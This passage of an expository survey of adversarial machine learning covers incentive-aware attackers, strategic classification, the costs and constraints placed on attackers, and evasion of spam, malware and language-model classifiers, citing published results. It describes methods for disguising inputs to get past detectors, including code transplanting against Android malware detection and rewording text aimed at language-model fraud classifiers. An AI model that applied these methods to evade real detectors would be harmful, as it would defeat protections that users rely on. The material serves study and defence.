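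On the transaction data, nearly every test example could get past one undefended neural network, at an average profit of $125. On the loan data, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000, because the whole loan is counted as gain. That is reasonable for someone who never intends to repay, but a borrower who does gains much less, so we can learn little about ordinary applicants from these figures.

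The simplest defence is to ignore every feature that the attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues measured what this costs in accuracy.

| Data | All features | Without the changeable features | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Transactions | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

Ignoring those features lowers performance on the Twitter accounts by only 0.2 percentage points and leaves the attacker with nothing to alter, so a more sophisticated defence could improve on this very little. Kireev and colleagues trained defended classifiers only for the transactions and the loans.

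The defence mostly worked when the designer trained the classifier against the right kind of attacker with the right budget. A cost-bounded attacker made money only if he spent more than the designer had assumed. The paper also tests what happens when the designer prepares for the wrong kind of attacker.

On both collections, classifiers trained against a profit-seeker also held up better than undefended ones against an attacker with a fixed budget. Fixed-budget training protected less reliably against a profit-seeker. On the transactions it gave some protection, but with a budget of $30 accuracy fell so far that ignoring the changeable features was the better choice, as expected, since all three changes together cost only $20.30. On the loans it helped little, and with a budget of $4,000 the attacker's profit could even rise.

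Kireev and colleagues conclude that a designer who doesn't know the attacker's objective should assume that he wants a profit. Their two datasets, with partly assumed prices, are modest support for a general rule, and they name the need to estimate costs, budgets and gains as the main limitation. They point out that the designer needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a classifier that withstands cheap disguises also withstands expensive ones. By the same reasoning, she needs an upper bound on his gain. The more cautious she is about both numbers, the larger his assumed budgets become, and the closer she gets to training for the worst case again.

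### An attacker who wants a particular mistake

When a classifier has more than two classes, an attacker may also care which wrong label it assigns. Someone who wants to disrupt traffic gains more from turning a stop sign into a yield sign than from turning "no left turn" into "right turn only". *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024), which gives this example, describes an attacker by a table of utilities. Each entry u(y, y') is his gain, from 0 to 1, when the classifier assigns label y' to an item with true label y. He can make the same changes as the attacker in the minimax objective, and only his preferences differ.

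The worst-case attacker has a 1 in the table for every wrong label. No other attacker has a higher number anywhere, so Ehrenberg and colleagues can rewrite worst-case training as a defence against all possible tables at once:

minimize over f: max over u in Λ of E [ ℓ(y, f(x + δᵤ)) ]

Here ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, Λ is the set of all tables, and δᵤ is the change an attacker with table u would choose. Their alternative, strategic training, replaces Λ with a smaller set of tables the designer finds plausible. If that set contains only an attacker who wants nothing and changes nothing, strategic training reduces to ordinary training.

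Assuming the worst case, an attacker who is happy with any wrong label, can overstate the danger from more selective attackers. A network trained for that case on CIFAR-10 labelled 45.5% of images correctly against such an attacker. Against attackers who wanted one specific wrong label for each class, its accuracy averaged 69.9%, ranging from 59.8% against the hardest of them to 77.3% against the easiest.

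CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. In another experiment, Ehrenberg and colleagues assumed only that the attacker wants an image from one group to be classified as something in the other, for example a dog as a truck.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attacker wants to cross groups | Attacker accepts any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst-case | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
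| Against crossing only | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |

This mild assumption about motive raised accuracy by 6 points against attackers who fit it and by 5 points on unaltered images. It lowered accuracy by 12 points against an attacker who would accept any wrong label.

Training on the opposite assumption, that attackers stay within a group, helped less. Accuracy against such attackers rose from 49.6% to 52.5%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly. Ehrenberg and colleagues had observed that worst-case attacks already tend to stay within a group, since a dog is easier to turn into a cat than into a truck. Training against within-group attackers therefore differs little from training for the worst case.

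Ehrenberg and colleagues' results on German road signs are probably less good than they look. Their network trained against attackers who swap signs of the same shape was 64.9% accurate against those attackers, compared with 55.4% for a network given worst-case training. But it was also more accurate against the worst-case attacker, by 61.7% to 53.9%, which should not happen if worst-case training had worked properly. They had used a different batch size (the number of images a network processes between updates) for each method, because each worked well only with its own. They report that with the same batch size for both, the 64.9% drops to 57.0%, which removes most of the advantage.

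A designer might learn the attacker's table from earlier attacks. In simulations, Ehrenberg and colleagues recovered it completely from attacks on an undefended network, where the attacker got the label he wanted. On a network with worst-case training, many attacks produced some other label, so the table recovered from the labels alone was less accurate.

### Applicants who want a better decision

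*Adversaries With Incentives* includes people who are hardly attackers, such as a seller on an online marketplace who chooses or edits her photographs so that the site will classify her goods as high quality. If the site has underrated a good item, her editing corrects the mistake. Both she and the site then gain, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game.

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers that face people like this seller. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. A school could select pupils by the number of books in their homes, but books are cheap, and parents who knew the rule could fill an attic with books nobody reads.

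In their game, a designer, whom they call Jury, publishes a classifier f that outputs 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". An applicant, whom they call Contestant, has features x, sees the classifier, and may change his features to x' at a cost of c(x, x'). His best response is

Δ(x) = the x' that maximizes f(x') − c(x, x')

A rejected applicant gains 2 if the classifier's output changes from −1 to 1, so he follows the same rule as Dalvi's spammer and makes the lowest-cost change that gets him accepted, provided its cost is less than 2. The designer wants f(Δ(x)) to match the true label of the original x as often as possible. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still uses this definition of the game.

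Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam, using fake reviews on a Brazilian social network. It outperformed a standard classifier even with only a little gaming, and also when their assumptions about the spammers' costs were somewhat wrong. A college wants good students to get in, while the designer of a spam filter wants no spam delivered, and Hardt and colleagues give this difference as their reason for rejecting zero-sum models.

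Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with credit scores above 650, because they usually repay. A loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant. He can raise his score for $20 a point, by means that make him no more likely to repay. In the units of the formula, $1,000 is 2, so a point costs 0.04, and he will buy any number of points below 50. If the bank publishes a threshold of 650, everyone who started above 600 gets a loan. If it publishes 700, everyone who started above 650 gets one, which is what the bank wanted. An applicant who started at 640 needs 60 points, at a cost of 2.4, and gives up. (The figures are invented.)

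The bank can correct for gaming by moving a single number because of the form of the cost. Hardt and colleagues call a cost separable if

c(x, x') = max{0, c₂(x') − c₁(x)}

so that one part depends only on where the applicant ends up and the other only on where he starts. With such a cost, all applicants agree on which accepted combination of features is the cheapest to reach. An applicant can afford it if his c₁(x) is greater than the c₂ of that combination minus 2. Whatever classifier the designer publishes, it therefore ends up accepting everyone above some level of c₁, and she only has to find the best level. Hardt and colleagues prove that she can do this efficiently from labelled examples. For costs in general, they prove that even coming close to the best classifier is NP-hard.

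They assume that the designer knows the cost function. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption and lets the designer learn over many rounds from how applicants respond.

### Gaming a score and improving it

In the bank example, the points that applicants bought had no effect on whether they would repay, but some ways of raising a credit score do. An applicant who opens a few extra credit lines may raise his score without changing his finances, which is gaming. If he pays off his debts instead, his score rises and he probably becomes a safer borrower, which is improvement.

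The objective used by Hardt and colleagues treats gaming the classifier and really improving alike, because it compares the decision with the true label of the original features. If an applicant who was a bad risk pays off his debts, becomes a good risk and gets the loan, the decision counts as an error.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies which kind of effort a scoring rule encourages. Its model links people's efforts to their features through a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The model assumes that each added unit of effort is as burdensome as the last, and that people always put in effort to raise their scores.

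Suppose $100 spent paying off debt raises a credit score by 3 points, while $100 spent on new credit lines raises it by 5. An applicant who cares only about the score opens credit lines. If the bank halves the weight of credit lines in the score, the same $100 buys only 2.5 points, so he pays off debt instead. The bank gets safer borrowers by giving less weight to a feature, even if that feature predicted repayment well in its old records.

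When a classifier decides whom to accept, people stop making an effort once they expect to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models applicants who want to pass with reasonably high probability and who may misunderstand both the classifier and the causal graph.

To choose the right weights, the bank has to know that paying off debt makes people safer borrowers and that opening credit lines does not. Its records may show only that both are correlated with repayment. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that a designer who wants to encourage improvement has to get people to change features that cause the true label, and that identifying those features generally requires causal analysis. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, conclude that the designer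 therefore has to make some assumptions about the causal structure.

The school with the books has the same difficulty. Perhaps children do well because they read the books at home, or perhaps parents who buy books also help with homework. If reading is the cause, a family that buys books and reads them improves its child's prospects. If homework help is the cause, the family may only be gaming the school's rule. Admission records could look identical in both cases. Miller and colleagues add that defences that treat every change as gaming can be too strict, and that the word "gaming" often carries a moral judgement.

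This problem mostly doesn't arise in spam filtering, because adding the word "meeting" to a watch advertisement doesn't make recipients want the watch. It does arise when a designer applies the same mathematics to people who can change what the classifier is trying to predict.

### What stricter rules cost honest applicants

Raising the threshold to 700 kept out everyone the bank wanted to exclude, but it also made creditworthy applicants with scores between 650 and 700 pay for points they had not needed before.

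*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this cost the social burden and defines it as the average, over everyone who deserves acceptance, of the minimum each would have to spend to be accepted. Suppose the bank's creditworthy applicants have scores spread evenly from 650 to 800, and points still cost $20 each.

| Published threshold | Poor risks who get loans | Social burden |
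|---|---|---|
| 650 | Those who started between 600 and 650 | $0 |
| 675 | Those who started between 625 and 650 | $42 |
| 700 | None | $167 |

At a threshold of 700, a third of the creditworthy applicants have to buy points. They spend $500 each on average, which works out to $167 per creditworthy applicant.

Milli and colleagues prove that the pattern is general, provided that it takes more effort to look like a better risk and none to look like a worse one. As the institution raises its threshold from the level that would be best without gaming, its accuracy rises to a maximum and then falls, while the burden never falls. Any classifier that is more accurate under gaming than the original one therefore imposes a greater burden. The most accurate threshold, the Stackelberg solution that Hardt and colleagues look for, imposes the greatest burden of all thresholds worth considering. Milli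 and colleagues recommend that institutions weigh accuracy against burden and often choose a threshold between the original and the most accurate one.

The burden can also be unequal. Suppose a second group of applicants is just as creditworthy but pays $40 a point. With a threshold of 675, its social burden is $83, compared with $42 for the first group. With a threshold of 700, it is $333 compared with $167, so the gap grows from about $42 to $167. At the higher threshold, members of the second group who started between 650 and 675 can no longer afford to reach it, and the bank turns them away although they would have repaid. The burden still includes what they would have had to spend. Milli and colleagues find the same widening gap under two definitions of disadvantage.

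Dalvi's model assumes that legitimate senders never alter their mail. In practice, a legitimate sender whose messages kept bouncing would presumably start rewording them.

### Whether to train for the worst case

A designer who doesn't want to guess at motives can defend worst-case training with three premises:

1. She does not know what attackers want.
2. A classifier that withstands the most damaging permitted change withstands every permitted change, whoever makes it and for whatever reason.
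3. The protection is worth its price.

Premise 2 is true by the definition of a maximum, but it implies less than it seems to. The designer still has to specify which changes to allow. If changes cost money, how much an attacker will spend depends on what he stands to gain, so a uniform budget of $300 is already a guess about his motive. She also has to define damage. The usual loss treats all wrong labels alike, so training gives no more weight to a missed fraud of $5,000 than to one of $50. If she puts the real amounts into the loss, she needs much the same figures that Kireev and colleagues ask for.

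The designer usually also knows something about the attacker's motives. The designer of a spam filter, for example, knows that spammers want their mail delivered. Ehrenberg and colleagues argue that most people who alter features are pursuing their own interests and that deliberate saboteurs are probably the exception. This is plausible, but they offer it as a starting point and test it only on simulated attackers. Such guesses can also be wrong. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is designed to make the filter block legitimate mail so that the user will switch it off, and a designer who assumed that spammers gain nothing from blocked legitimate mail would not anticipate it.

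The drawback in premise 3 can be large. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, worst-case training reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 93.1% to 79.8%, a loss the designer accepts whether or not anyone attacks. Under the worst attack, the same training raised accuracy from zero to 45.5%. If all errors are equally bad, it produces more correct labels overall only when attackers alter more than about 23% of the images. That threshold is lower if errors caused by an attacker are worse than accidental ones, as they may well be. Campi and colleagues cite several other studies in which worst-case training reduced accuracy on unaltered data or made overfitting more severe. Worst-case training is also slower. Ehrenberg and colleagues needed 85 seconds for each pass through the training images, compared with 17.5 for ordinary training.

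The main reply in favour of assuming the worst case is that an attacker who knows the defender has guessed a motive can choose attacks that the guess doesn't cover. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this with a second type of network. They trained it only against attackers who wanted animals labelled as vehicles or vehicles labelled as animals, then let an attacker who knew this try to cause mistakes within each group. It labelled 23.8% of images correctly, compared with 46.4% for a network with worst-case training. Against the attackers it was trained for, it scored 69.8%, compared with 56.8% for the worst-case network.

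Guessing the attacker's motive correctly raised accuracy on attacked images by 13 points, and guessing wrong lowered it by almost 23. On those figures, a designer should be at least 63% sure of the motive before relying on it. She might accept somewhat less certainty, since the network was also 12.6 points more accurate on unaltered images.

A defender who is unsure what the attacker wants can hedge by mixing other attackers into the training. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this with attackers who want one specific wrong label per class. They found that more mixing protected better against wrong guesses about the attacker's goal but reduced the benefit of right ones. Even with all the weight on the mixture, the network did worse under the most damaging wrong guess than a network given worst-case training.

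The designer of a road-sign classifier that saboteurs might attack may reasonably choose the minimax objective because she cannot be sure enough of anyone's motive. The bank has much less reason to choose it. Under this objective, an attack on a creditworthy applicant lowers his credit score until the bank refuses him. A bank that trained against this would have to consider lending to people with low scores, in case they were good borrowers who had made themselves look bad, which no applicant who wants a loan has a reason to do.

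## What can be altered, and what must stay the same

Worst-case training protects a classifier against every change in the permitted set S, so researchers have to define S. They limit the attacker in three main ways. They cap the distance between the altered item and the original, assign a penalty to each change, or specify which changes are possible. The changes must also preserve the item's true label, because otherwise the classifier's new answer may be correct.

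### Distance budgets

Suppose a filter counts the links, pictures and exclamation marks in an email. A spammer starts with the features (10, 6, 9) and changes them to (13, 6, 5) by adding three links and removing four exclamation marks. How far the email has moved depends on the measure:

- L0 counts the features that changed, so the distance is 2.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5.
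- L∞ is the largest change to any one feature, here 4.

A second spammer starts with the same email and removes six exclamation marks, which gives (10, 6, 3). His change has an L0 distance of only 1, but L2 and L∞ distances of 6. A perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest distance the threat model allows. An L∞ budget of 4 permits the first spammer's change and forbids the second's, while an L0 budget of 1 does the reverse.

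L2 and L∞ also depend on the units. If the filter recorded the size of an email in bytes instead of kilobytes, a change of one kilobyte would count as 1,000 instead of 1 and far outweigh changes to the other features. This is mostly not a problem for images, because every feature is the brightness of one colour at one pixel, on the same scale from 0 to 255.

The usual budget for CIFAR-10's small photographs is an L∞ distance of 8/255, which lets the attacker change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8 steps out of 255. People rarely notice such changes. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under this budget in 2017. In 2024 Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, then a record on the standard attacks used by the public leaderboard RobustBench. The same network labelled about 94% of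 unaltered images correctly, while the best undefended networks come close to 100%.

### A price for every change

Distance treats all features alike, but a cost function like the one in Dalvi's model can give each its own price. Lowd and Meek use a price aᵢ for each feature i:

c(x', x) = Σ aᵢ |x'ᵢ − xᵢ|

If each link has a cost of 2 and each exclamation mark a cost of 0.5, the first spammer's total cost is 8 and the second's is 3. When every feature is yes-or-no and has a cost of 1, the total cost is the number of changed features, which is the L0 distance.

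In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik pointed out a flaw in this formula in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*. If every word has a weight of 1, a spammer who replaces "money" with "cash" gets a penalty of 2, because one word disappears and another appears, while one who just deletes "money" gets a penalty of 1. But deletion is surely worse for the spammer, since readers understand "cash" perfectly well and a sentence with the word missing may no longer work as a sales pitch.

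Li and Vorobeychik therefore group features into classes of near-equivalents, such as synonyms or misspellings, and assume that a swap within a class takes the attacker less effort. In their simulated attacks on emails from the Enron collection, these swaps considerably reduced the effort needed for evasion, and larger classes reduced it further. A designer who measures the attacker's effort by the distance between the original and altered features will underestimate how often the attacker can evade the classifier.

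Designers often keep only the most informative features so that a classifier doesn't fit accidents of the training data, but this can make the classifier easier to evade. If a filter's vocabulary contains "money" but not "cash", an attacker who replaces "money" with "cash" removes a suspicious word, and the filter doesn't see the replacement. Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of classifier using between 5 and 1,000 words from the Enron emails as features. The classifiers tended to reach their lowest error with more words under attack than without an attack.

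One remedy is to replace each class of substitutes with a single feature that records whether any member of the class is present. This approach often beat two methods designed for adversarial settings on the Enron emails, but it did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. The designer also has to think of the substitutes before the spammer does.

Li and Vorobeychik's later paper, *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (2018), distinguishes two ways cost can restrain an attacker. One attacker has a fixed budget and, like Dalvi's spammer, stops as soon as the item passes. The other has no fixed budget and weighs cost against how harmless the item looks to the classifier, so he keeps altering it past the threshold as long as each change lowers the score by more than it costs. When changes cost little, the second attacker produces more heavily disguised items.

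### Changes that would break the program

In software, some changes are impossible. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) worked out which changes are possible against Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. Drebin inspects an app without running it. Its yes-or-no features include which permissions the app requests, which sensitive system functions it calls and which web addresses it contains. Drebin adds up the weights of the features that are present, much as the spam filter adds up word scores.

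An attacker can usually add features without breaking an app. The app still works if it requests an unnecessary permission or contains a web address in code that never runs. Removing a feature is harder. An app that no longer requests permission to send text messages cannot send them. The attacker can hide a call to a system function by encrypting it, but the decryption code may add suspicious calls of its own, and a small mistake can make Android close the app. Demontis and colleagues therefore let their strongest simulated attacker add any feature but remove features only from the compiled code, not from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components.

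These rules did not protect Drebin much. The researchers set it to flag 1% of harmless apps and assumed the attacker knew all its weights. After the attacker changed two features in each malicious app, Drebin detected only 60% of them.

They then capped the size of each weight. The largest weight in the standard detector was about 2.5, so one well-chosen change could lower an app's score by that much. With the cap, the largest weight was 0.5, and the attacker needed fifteen changes to reduce detection to 60%. (The paper describes this as an improvement of about ten times, though fifteen divided by two is 7.5.) Detection without an attack was only slightly worse than before.

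Demontis and colleagues argue that an attacker who has to change many features will probably break his app or leave traces of tampering. But these attacks altered only lists of features, and nobody built the modified apps to test whether fifteen changes are a serious obstacle. The paper's test on real apps used a commercial tool that scrambles code to protect it from copying. Detection stayed at 90% or higher, but the tool's changes were not designed to evade Drebin.

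### From numbers back to working objects

An attack algorithm usually alters a feature vector, but the attacker needs an actual object, such as an app, with the altered features. Let z be an app and φ the procedure that computes its features, so that x = φ(z). The algorithm returns an altered vector x + δ. The attacker must then find an app z' for which φ(z') = x + δ, and such an app may not exist.

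*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with network traffic. A detector records the number of connections, the bytes per connection and the total bytes. Ten connections of 500 bytes make 5,000 bytes. If an algorithm lowers the total to 4,000 and leaves the other two features alone, no computer could send traffic with the resulting features.

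Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of vectors the feature space and the set of real objects the problem space. They list four things that anyone who designs an attack in the problem space should specify:

- The available transformations: what the attacker can do to the object, for instance add code but not delete it.
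- The semantics he must preserve. Malware has to go on doing its damage. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice researchers run both on a set of tests.
- Plausibility. A person who inspects the object should find nothing odd about it.
- Robustness to preprocessing. The alteration has to survive whatever cleaning happens before classification. A web address planted in code that never runs fails here if the detector first discards such code.

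Meeting these conditions also changes features the attacker didn't want to change. To add one harmless-looking system call, he has to supply valid parameters and import whatever the call depends on, and the detector may record these as further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features, η, so the finished app has the features x + δ + η. As an invented example, suppose the attacker has to lower the score by 1.0 and picks a call that lowers it by 1.2. If the imports it needs raise the score by 0.4, he ends up 0.2 short. In another app, the same call might need different imports and succeed. He generally can't calculate the side effects in advance, so he has to build the app and test it.

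If a permitted change to an object fools the classifier, so does some permitted change to its features, provided that the rules for features allow everything the attacker can really do. The reverse is also true if the attacker can turn every permitted feature vector into a real object. Someone editing a digital image can do this because they can set each pixel independently, but someone editing an app usually can't.

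The gap makes attacks harder, but Pierazzi and colleagues showed that they are still practical. Their program cuts working pieces of code out of harmless apps and transplants them into malware, which takes a few minutes per app on average. In experiments on 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, the modified malware evaded both Drebin and the hardened version with capped weights. Like the earlier attack, this one assumes full knowledge of the detector. But it undermines the argument that changing many features is too difficult, because the program makes the changes automatically.

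### Training on changes nobody could make

Dyrmishi and colleagues needed about 45 seconds to produce each altered Windows program, but 0.002 seconds to produce an altered feature vector. Designers could save a lot of work if training a classifier on quick, unrealistic changes also protected it against realistic ones. The researchers tested this approach in three domains.

For text, DistilBERT, a small language model, classified film reviews, tweets and news. The realistic attack replaced words with synonyms, and the unrealistic one misspelled words. A spelling and grammar checker undid 87% of the successful misspelling attacks but only 7% of the synonym attacks. The second classifier detected traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The realistic attack kept related features consistent, while the unrealistic one, projected gradient descent, ignored these relations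 and never produced a valid feature vector. For malware, the realistic attack altered actual program files and ran each one on an isolated machine to check that it still worked.

The table shows the percentage of realistically altered items that each classifier labelled correctly. The text rows use one of two synonym attacks, and the malware row uses gradient descent as the unrealistic attack.

| Data | No defence | Trained on unrealistic changes | Trained on realistic changes |
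|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic: Neris | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic: Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic: Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic altered examples protected text classifiers slightly, botnet classifiers completely and malware classifiers hardly at all. Using four times as many altered examples barely changed the text and malware results.

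The botnet result for Rbot deserves some suspicion because the detector performed poorly on unaltered traffic. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how often a detector ranks a random botnet item as more suspicious than a random normal one, where guessing gives 50%. The Rbot detector scored only 63.5%, so its perfect resistance to attack is not very impressive. The Neris detector scored 97%, so its rise in resistance from 0% to 100% is more convincing.

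This worked for the botnet detector because both attacks changed the features in nearly the same direction and relied mostly on one feature, the bytes sent from a port commonly used for encrypted web traffic. A detector that had learned to rely less on that feature could resist either attack. The two text attacks also changed the features in similar directions, but the misspellings covered a smaller range of ways to disguise the text.

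In the malware experiment, the realistic attack and gradient descent made changes that differed in both direction and size. Dyrmishi and colleagues divided the length of each change by the distance from the original malware to the nearest program that the detector correctly recognized as harmless. The average ratio was 42 for the realistic attack and 0.02 for gradient descent, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from unrealistic changes and how much from small ones. Obeying some of the rules was not enough. Another attack respected every constraint the researchers had written down for the features, and training on it left accuracy at 75.8%, slightly below the undefended detector's.

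### When the true label changes

These percentages rest on the assumption that the original label is still correct after the alteration, so y(x + δ) = y(x) for every δ in S. If this fails for some δ, worst-case training penalizes the classifier for labeling the altered input correctly.

In a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten 3, darkening a few dozen pixels can close the two gaps and turn the digit into an 8. Darkening the same number of pixels scattered over the background leaves a speckled 3. Both changes have the same L0 distance, so no L0 budget can permit one and forbid the other. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every digit into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess.

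In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a neglected kind of adversarial example, in which a small change makes people read a different digit while the classifier's output stays the same. An ordinary adversarial example changes the output but not the true label. They found the neglected kind for several models trained to be robust, including models with a mathematical proof that no change within the budget could alter the output. The proofs were correct, but the models still misclassified these images because the output should have changed with the digit.

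They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models worse at noticing these changes. In the extreme case, a classifier labels every image within a distance ε of a 3 as a 3, so it misclassifies any image within that distance that is now an 8. A larger ε looks like a stronger defence but produces more of these mistakes.

Even the small standard budget for CIFAR-10 may let an attack change an image so much that its label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the altered images that had defeated their best network. From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off at about 90%, because some attacks had produced images that no longer matched their labels. If so, part of the gap between the network's 74% accuracy and 100% comes from errors in the test.

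Suppose a designer trains a spam filter to keep the same output after any three word changes. A spammer's email contains "buy" and "watch". He deletes both and adds "meeting", which leaves a note about a meeting. The filter has to block this note, so it also blocks a colleague's email with the same words. The designer loses legitimate mail to stop an altered email that was useless to the spammer anyway. Li and Vorobeychik exclude such cases with their cost budget. Past a certain cost, the altered email no longer serves the attacker's purpose, so he sends the original.

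Li and Vorobeychik define an item's label by who produced it, so a message from a spammer is spam whatever it contains, and no alteration can change that. The harmless watch message that a spammer sends to corrupt a filter's training data shows why someone might want this definition. But a filter that uses only a message's words has no information about the sender's intentions, and the person reading the inbox cares about what arrives. If the label depends on content instead, the assumption that an alteration leaves it unchanged has to be checked.

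Malware that no longer runs is a clearer case, since it harms nobody. Researchers who attack feature vectors may still count it as a success if the detector misses it. Evasion rates measured this way, including the 40% of malware that got past Drebin after two changes, are best read as what an attacker could do if all his altered apps worked. Pierazzi and colleagues criticize an earlier attack on Android detectors because so many of its altered apps failed. The attack could change a program's behaviour substantially, which may explain the failures.

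With loan applicants, an alteration can be meant to change the true label, as when someone pays off his debts and becomes a safer borrower. In other cases, the original input has no correct label to preserve. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, started from images that belonged to none of the classifier's classes, such as a handwritten digit given to a network trained to recognize only animals and vehicles. A CIFAR-10 network classified such images with an average confidence of 53%, but after small changes it classified them as cats with close to 100% confidence. Programs designed to reject foreign images caught about 85% of the unaltered ones, but in the worst case they missed 99.8% of the altered ones. Against some robustly trained networks, these attacks produced the attacker's chosen label up to four times as often as attacks that began with ordinary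 images.

### Whether small changes matter to attackers

The attacker in that last experiment still had a distance budget, but he chose the starting image himself. Limiting how far an image can move from its starting point loses much of its purpose when nobody cares what the starting image was.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this complaint about the field as a whole in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Papers on adversarial examples often cited security as a motivation but studied changes too small for people to notice. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing case of a real attacker who has to work under that restriction. A person who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it up. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition can show the camera anything, since the owner isn't there to become suspicious.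 A spammer has to keep his sales pitch but can rewrite everything else.

Attackers differ in what they have to preserve. Some must keep the content of a particular item. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match, for example, needs viewers to be able to follow it, but can crop the picture or add a border even if viewers notice. Others can submit any item that does a certain job, or any item that doesn't arouse suspicion, and some have no restriction at all. None of these attackers is confined to an L∞ ball of radius 8/255, which lets each input feature change by at most 8/255.

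Defenders of small changes usually concede most of this criticism but argue that such changes are a minimal test. If a tiny alteration makes a classifier label a cat as a truck when the image still looks exactly like a cat, the classifier has not learned what cats look like, and an attacker with more freedom can only do better. The test is also precise enough for researchers to compare defences and catch exaggerated claims.

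An attacker who is not limited to small changes to a digital image can still make them, so a classifier that fails against small changes also fails against this attacker. This holds as long as the permitted changes are too small to alter the image's correct label. The argument is weaker for other data, because a detector can fail on feature vectors that no program or network connection could produce, and an attacker cannot use those failures.

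In every domain, passing the minimal test is less informative than failing it. Passing meant little for the malware classifiers, because the disguises that worked lay far outside the range of small changes tested. The digit classifiers with proofs of robustness passed their test, but they were so insensitive that their output stayed the same after changes that should have altered it. The minimal test is useful for finding bad image classifiers, but a security claim needs a separate argument about what the attacker can do. Gilmer and colleagues were right that papers often left this argument out.

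### Language models as classifiers

A company can now ask a language model whether an email is fraudulent. This removes one difficulty of attacking malware classifiers, which is finding a program that matches a list of numbers. The language model's input is the text itself, cut into short pieces, so the attacker can submit the email as he wrote it.

The lack of an agreed way to measure how far one text is from another makes the other difficulties worse. Counting changed words can understate or overstate the change in meaning. Inserting "don't" into "you have to pay this invoice" adds one word and reverses the meaning, while a full paraphrase may change every word and still request the same payment. A designer could instead compare the numerical representations that another language model computes for the two texts, but her limit on changes would then depend on a model that an attacker might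 also fool.

Dyrmishi and colleagues use four conditions from earlier work on text instead of a distance measure. The altered sentence should keep its meaning, stay grammatical, overlap with the original and not look suspicious. They accept synonym swaps as realistic on these grounds. But their own example changes "poorly executed comedy" to "faintly executed comedy", which a reader might not take as a complaint. The swaps cut their model's accuracy on film reviews from 84% to 5.5%. Some of those errors may be on reviews whose meaning had changed or become unclear, so the figure probably exaggerates the model's weakness, though hardly by enough to suggest that the model is robust.

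Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the move to language models has made the research problems less clearly defined. With images, everyone could check whether an attack had stayed within the budget. They point out that a decade of work still made slow progress on small changes to images, which they call a toy problem, and that researchers often overestimated their defences because they tested them poorly.

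Their complaint covers language models in general, where people may also disagree about whether an output counts as a failure. A classifier is an easier case, because its output is one of a few labels and anyone can see whether it changed. It is still unclear which rewritten emails count as the same attack. For fraud, the designer could ask whether a reader would still send the money. That is close to what the fraudster cares about, but people would have to read a great many emails to answer it.

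## What the attacker knows about the classifier

Whether an attacker can find permitted changes that fool the classifier depends on what he knows about it. The spammer in Dalvi's model knows the score of every word, so he can calculate which changes will get his email past the filter with the least effort. A spammer who knows only that the filter blocked his last email can't calculate this and needs another way to find changes that work.

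The kinds of knowledge listed in a threat model combine into four usual cases, from most knowledge to least. (Parameters are the numbers that training produces, such as word scores.)

| Case | Features | Training data | Type of model | Parameters | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Computes them himself |
| Queries with scores | Usually | No | Sometimes | No | Labels and confidence |
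| Queries with labels only | Usually | No | Sometimes | No | Labels |
| No access | Usually | The same or similar data | No | No | None before the attack |

A real attacker's knowledge does not always match a single row of the table. For example, an attacker who has the training data and knows the learning algorithm can retrain the model and get parameters close to the original's.

### Following the gradient

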